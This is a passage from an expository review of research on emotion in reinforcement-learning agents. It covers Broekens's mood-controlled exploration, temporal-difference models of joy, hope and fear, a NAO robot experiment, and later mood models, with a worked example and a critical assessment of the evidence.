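Before defending his thesis, Broekens worked on a second test of mood-controlled exploration. In *Strategies for Affect-Controlled Action-Selection in Soar-RL*, Hogewoning, Broekens and colleagues (2007) applied the idea in Soar, a general framework for programs that reason and act. In a Soar program, some rules propose actions, others create preferences among them, and the program uses those preferences to choose what to do. Soar-RL is a version of Soar that also learns from reward.

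The team combined Broekens's fixed coupling between mood and β with Schweighofer and Doya's self-tuning method, and added a chi-square test, a standard check on whether results differ from what chance would produce. The test could be useful because luck also affects the mood signal, and an agent that reacts to every unlucky stretch will explore when nothing has changed.

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), reports that the hybrid did not improve on the results of the two methods it came from in a maze task. The plain mood signal may already have provided most of the available benefit in such a small task, or the two methods may have interfered with each other. The comparison was between ways of using affect, so it can't show whether affect alone is enough, or whether an agent without it would have done as well.

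### From one mood to several emotions

Broekens later worked at Delft University of Technology, where he supervised a master's thesis that reversed the question. Jacobs (2013), in *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*, looked for quantities inside an ordinary learning agent that rise and fall as human emotions do. Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker (2015), in *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear*, then proposed two such quantities. The learned value of the agent's situation, V(s), models hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative, because both emotions anticipate a gain or a loss. A signal similar to the temporal-difference error models joy and distress. That error is

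δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s is the place it was in and s′ is the place it has reached.

Suppose a mouse eats a piece of cheese worth 1 at the end of every trip through a maze. It starts with no expectations and corrects half of each error. Eating ends the trip, so no later value counts and the error is simply 1 − V. Using this error as the measure of joy gives:

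| Trip | Hope just before eating (V) | Joy on eating (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The mouse's joy fades as the cheese becomes familiar. Psychologists call this habituation, and people show it when they hear the same joke repeatedly. Hope appears only after the first joy and then grows. The mouse arrives on its fifth trip with a hope of about 0.94, and if the cheese is missing, it experiences distress of the same size. Its hope then halves on each further trip without cheese, a pattern called extinction.

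Jacobs tested the mapping with an agent that collected rewards in a maze. Across the experiments, Jacobs varied the discount factor, added a penalty for collisions, made the results of actions less predictable, and moved either the reward or the agent. Jacobs concluded that the simulated emotions occurred and developed as emotion theory predicts. Broekens and colleagues also reported that their simulations reproduced the dynamics of emotion, including habituation and extinction.

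The table shows why this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The errors of any learner that corrects them will shrink with repetition, so the simulations were bound to produce habituation. They show that joy could be something like a temporal-difference error, but the results would have been much the same if the error corresponded to some other feeling that fades with familiarity.

In the 2007 mazes, mood controlled exploration by setting β. Jacobs instead set β by hand and observed how joy and hope changed as a result. In Jacobs's work, the emotions had no effect on what the agent did or learned.

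### All emotions as prediction errors

Moerland and colleagues point out a weakness in using value to measure hope. Value depends on where the experimenter puts zero on the reward scale. Suppose a task never ends and the experimenter subtracts 1 from the reward at every step. With a γ of 0.5, the value of every place falls by 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). A place worth 0.5 is now worth −1.5, so what counted as hope now counts as fear. But every option has become worse by the same amount, and once the agent has learned the new values, its choices and temporal-difference errors are the same as before. The thesis's mood signal is also unchanged, because the subtraction lowers its short-term and long-term averages equally.

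In 2016, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker instead derived hope and fear from the errors that an agent expects. The agent uses its learned model to simulate what may happen next. A predicted positive error counts as hope, and a predicted negative one as fear. The simulation therefore produces the emotion, whereas in the thesis mood determined how much the agent simulated.

Broekens generalised the idea in 2018 as the temporal-difference reinforcement learning theory of emotion. He proposed that all emotions are manifestations of temporal-difference errors, as Lycklama à Nijeholt explains in a 2023 master's thesis. Joy and distress correspond to errors that have just occurred, and hope and fear to errors that the agent anticipates. In 2019, Broekens and Dai added a model of regret.

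### Why call a signal an emotion?

*Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* (2017), published a year before Broekens's general theory, set out four challenges for the field. The first was to justify the psychological labels given to quantities in a learning program. Psychologists think that a person's sense of control over a situation helps determine the emotion it produces. One existing model measured control by comparing the value of the agent's present situation with that of the next, which indicates how completely the agent has learned its world. Broekens pointed out that the gap in value between the best and worst next situations is an equally plausible measure, since it indicates how much the agent's choice matters. The two measures can give different results, and the learning program doesn't determine which one is control.

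The case for equating joy with the temporal-difference error has the same difficulty. The error correlates with dopamine activity, which correlates with euphoria. Joy and the error both fade with repetition, and both depend on what the individual expected. Broekens asks whether this means that joy equals the error, and answers that researchers need testable hypotheses. His standard was lower in 2007, when he argued that a number could count as affect because it denoted how good or bad things were for the agent.

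The second challenge was therefore to create benchmarks. Each would include a learning task, a prediction of which emotion should appear when, and conditions that psychologists know strengthen or weaken that emotion. For example, an agent learning to cross a slippery slope should always show some fear, but less after each successful crossing. Broekens wanted psychologists to help design the tasks and everyone to run them in a shared simulator, so that differences in programming could not explain differences in results. If a signal passed, critics who rejected its emotion label would first have to explain why it had passed.

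That last rule requires carefully designed benchmarks. Surprise, like joy, fades with repetition, so a test of habituation can't distinguish the two. A useful benchmark would have to include situations where the two labels predict different reactions, such as an unexpected loss, which should produce surprise without joy.

Broekens's third challenge is how an emotion should influence action. The emotion could change the values of actions, the settings that govern choice, or the reward the agent learns from. He gives his own earlier work as an example of leaving this choice unexplained, and asks why mood should influence settings such as β rather than the action values themselves.

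In the same paper, Broekens suggests another way to connect mood with exploration. A good mood makes people attend to the big picture, and a slightly bad one to detail. He proposes adding a small positive or negative bias to the temporal-difference error to see whether the agent then explores more in a good mood and exploits more in a bad one. This type-B coupling is the opposite of the one that did best in the 2007 mazes.

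The proposed mechanism might not produce that result. Suppose an agent gives every untried action a value of 0, and its mood adds 0.1 to every error. An action that brings no reward then acquires a positive value and looks better than untried ones, so the agent has less reason to explore. A negative bias makes familiar actions look worse than untried ones, which encourages exploration. In this simple case, the agent would behave like type A.

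The fourth challenge was to specify what benefits to expect and where. Most researchers measured average reward, which can miss the benefit of an emotion. Fear may make an animal freeze, which gives it time to take in more information, but freezing is useless in a maze where nothing happens until the agent moves. Broekens also argued that an emotion could be useful even if it didn't improve the agent's own learning, because it could help people understand a robot.

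### A robot that says it is scared

Lycklama à Nijeholt tested that last possibility at Delft, with Broekens as daily supervisor. Sixty-one adults each taught NAO, a humanoid robot, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on command. The robot asked for a colour, tried one, and asked whether it was right. Participants could influence its learning only through the order in which they named the colours.

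Each participant worked with one of three versions of the robot. One showed no emotion. Another used poses and spoken phrases to express joy when its latest temporal-difference error was above 0.2, distress when it was below −0.2, and hope or fear when it predicted such an error. The third also named the colour it hoped for or feared. All three learned in the same way and explored on the same fixed schedule, with the chance of an exploratory choice falling from 70% to 10%, so the robot's emotions did not control how it learned or explored.

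The display made no significant difference to how quickly the robot learned or to which colours people chose. Participants rated the robot with emotions as more novel than the neutral one, at 3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale (p = 0.034). That p-value is adjusted for comparing three robots but not for testing the eight qualities the questionnaires measured, and the combined tests of those qualities found no significant effect.

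Lycklama à Nijeholt concludes that such expressions neither help nor hurt in a simple task. But with about 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The task also gave people little reason to use the robot's emotions, as Lycklama à Nijeholt acknowledges. People could easily remember which colours the robot had learned, and if it was afraid of red, they still had to teach it red. One participant suspected that the robot feared colours with negative associations. A better test would use a task too complex for the teacher to follow completely, and a partly autonomous robot whose teacher can step in when it looks afraid.

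Earlier results were also modest. Lycklama à Nijeholt describes a study in which Rossi and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of a robot expressing such emotions. The results were inconclusive about whether this made the robot's learning easier to understand. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) found a slight improvement and called for a larger study.

### A field of separate experiments

By the time of their survey, Moerland and colleagues could gather 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement-learning agents. They sorted them partly by what the emotion changes:

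| What the emotion changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The reward | The agent receives extra reward when its overall well-being improves |
| The agent's description of its situation | A robot learns separate action values for when it is afraid |
| The settings for learning | Surprise lowers the learning rate |
| The choice of action | Mood sets β |
| Nothing | Joy and hope only show how learning is going |

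Broekens's work on exploration belongs in the fourth row, although according to the survey β is technically also a learning setting. The other papers disagree on which emotions should encourage exploration. In Kubota and Wakisaka (2010), happiness leads to exploration by steering the agent towards places it has not visited recently. In *Modulating Reinforcement-Learning Parameters Using Agent Emotions* (Von Haugwitz, 2012), anger makes the agent's choices more random, which is closer to type A.

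Von Haugwitz's agents competed in an environment that was hostile at first. Once the hostile elements had gone, agents whose emotions adjusted their learning settings did "marginally" better than those with fixed settings. The survey's table of results lists this simply as an increase in average reward. Fear and surprise were changing other settings at the same time, so the gain may not have come from exploration.

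Williams and colleagues (2015) did not choose a direction in advance. As the survey describes it, they trained a navigating robot to adjust its own settings in response to signals such as pain, novelty and progress, and named the resulting patterns afterwards. They called one pattern "happy" because it responded to progress and control and made the robot travel faster. Another, which responded to pain and novelty and made the robot travel slower, they called "fear". Moerland and colleagues recommend this approach because they expect it to transfer more easily between problems. It would also let an agent discover whether type A or type B suits its task, which the thesis's agents could not do.

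The survey is favourable but cautious about learning, concluding that emotions "may be a useful inspiration" for improving it. Many researchers had compared their emotional agents with unemotional ones and found faster learning or higher reward. But most had designed their own test, and the survey found no emotional scenario that other researchers had reproduced. It was often unclear from a paper how the program worked. Most of the environments were also small, so it was unclear whether the methods would work in complex ones. Broekens was one of the survey's three authors, and these criticisms apply to his own mazes too.

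### Mood after the thesis

Some psychologists and neuroscientists developed models closer to the thesis's original mood signal. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), Eldar, Rutledge, Dolan and Niv proposed that mood reflects how recent outcomes have differed from expectations. In its simplest form, such a mood is a running average of prediction errors:

m ← m + η · (δ − m)

Here m is mood, and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older errors lose their influence. This mood returns to neutral when rewards become predictable, much as Broekens's does. But it is based on how each outcome differs from what the agent expected in that situation, while Broekens compares recent reward with the agent's usual reward overall.

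Mood also has a different role in the two models. In Eldar and colleagues' model, a good mood makes outcomes seem more rewarding than they are, so the agent raises its expectations faster. This helps when many things improve together. In spring, for example, an animal that finds unexpected fruit on several trees has reason to expect more on the others.

Bennett, Davidson and Niv extended this approach in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (2022). In their model, mood accumulates the "advantage" of recent actions, meaning how much better each action was than the agent would usually expect in that situation. They argue that an agent could use this mood to keep changing its behaviour in a direction that has been working. In both models, mood affects what the agent learns, whereas in the thesis it affects how strictly the agent acts on what it has learned.

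Research on people also suggests that a good-bad scale may be too simple for controlling exploration. Using a foraging task, van Dooren, de Kleijn and colleagues (2021) found that people's balance between exploring and exploiting depended on arousal, which the thesis left out, as well as on valence.

*Play with emotion* describes agents that learn to play a racing game, a much richer environment than the thesis's mazes. They use a modified version of Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising situations and explores from there, and that has done very well in tasks where rewards are hard to find. In the modified version, arousal influences which situations are selected. The arousal comes from a model of human demonstrations, not from the agent's own sequence of rewards, so the work doesn't test the thesis's 2007 coupling of affect and exploration.

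Leiden University's selected list of Broekens's publications runs to 2025, but no title after 2007 concerns mood-controlled exploration. In 2024 he published with Zhang, Hilpert and Jokinen on simulating emotions. He returned to exploration in 2017 and 2018 with Moerland and Jonker, but those papers deal with the agent's uncertainty about its value estimates and with the range of returns it might receive. Uncertainty can guide exploration more precisely than mood because it can direct an agent to the actions it knows least about, whereas a bad mood makes a type-A agent more random everywhere, even in parts of the maze it knows well.
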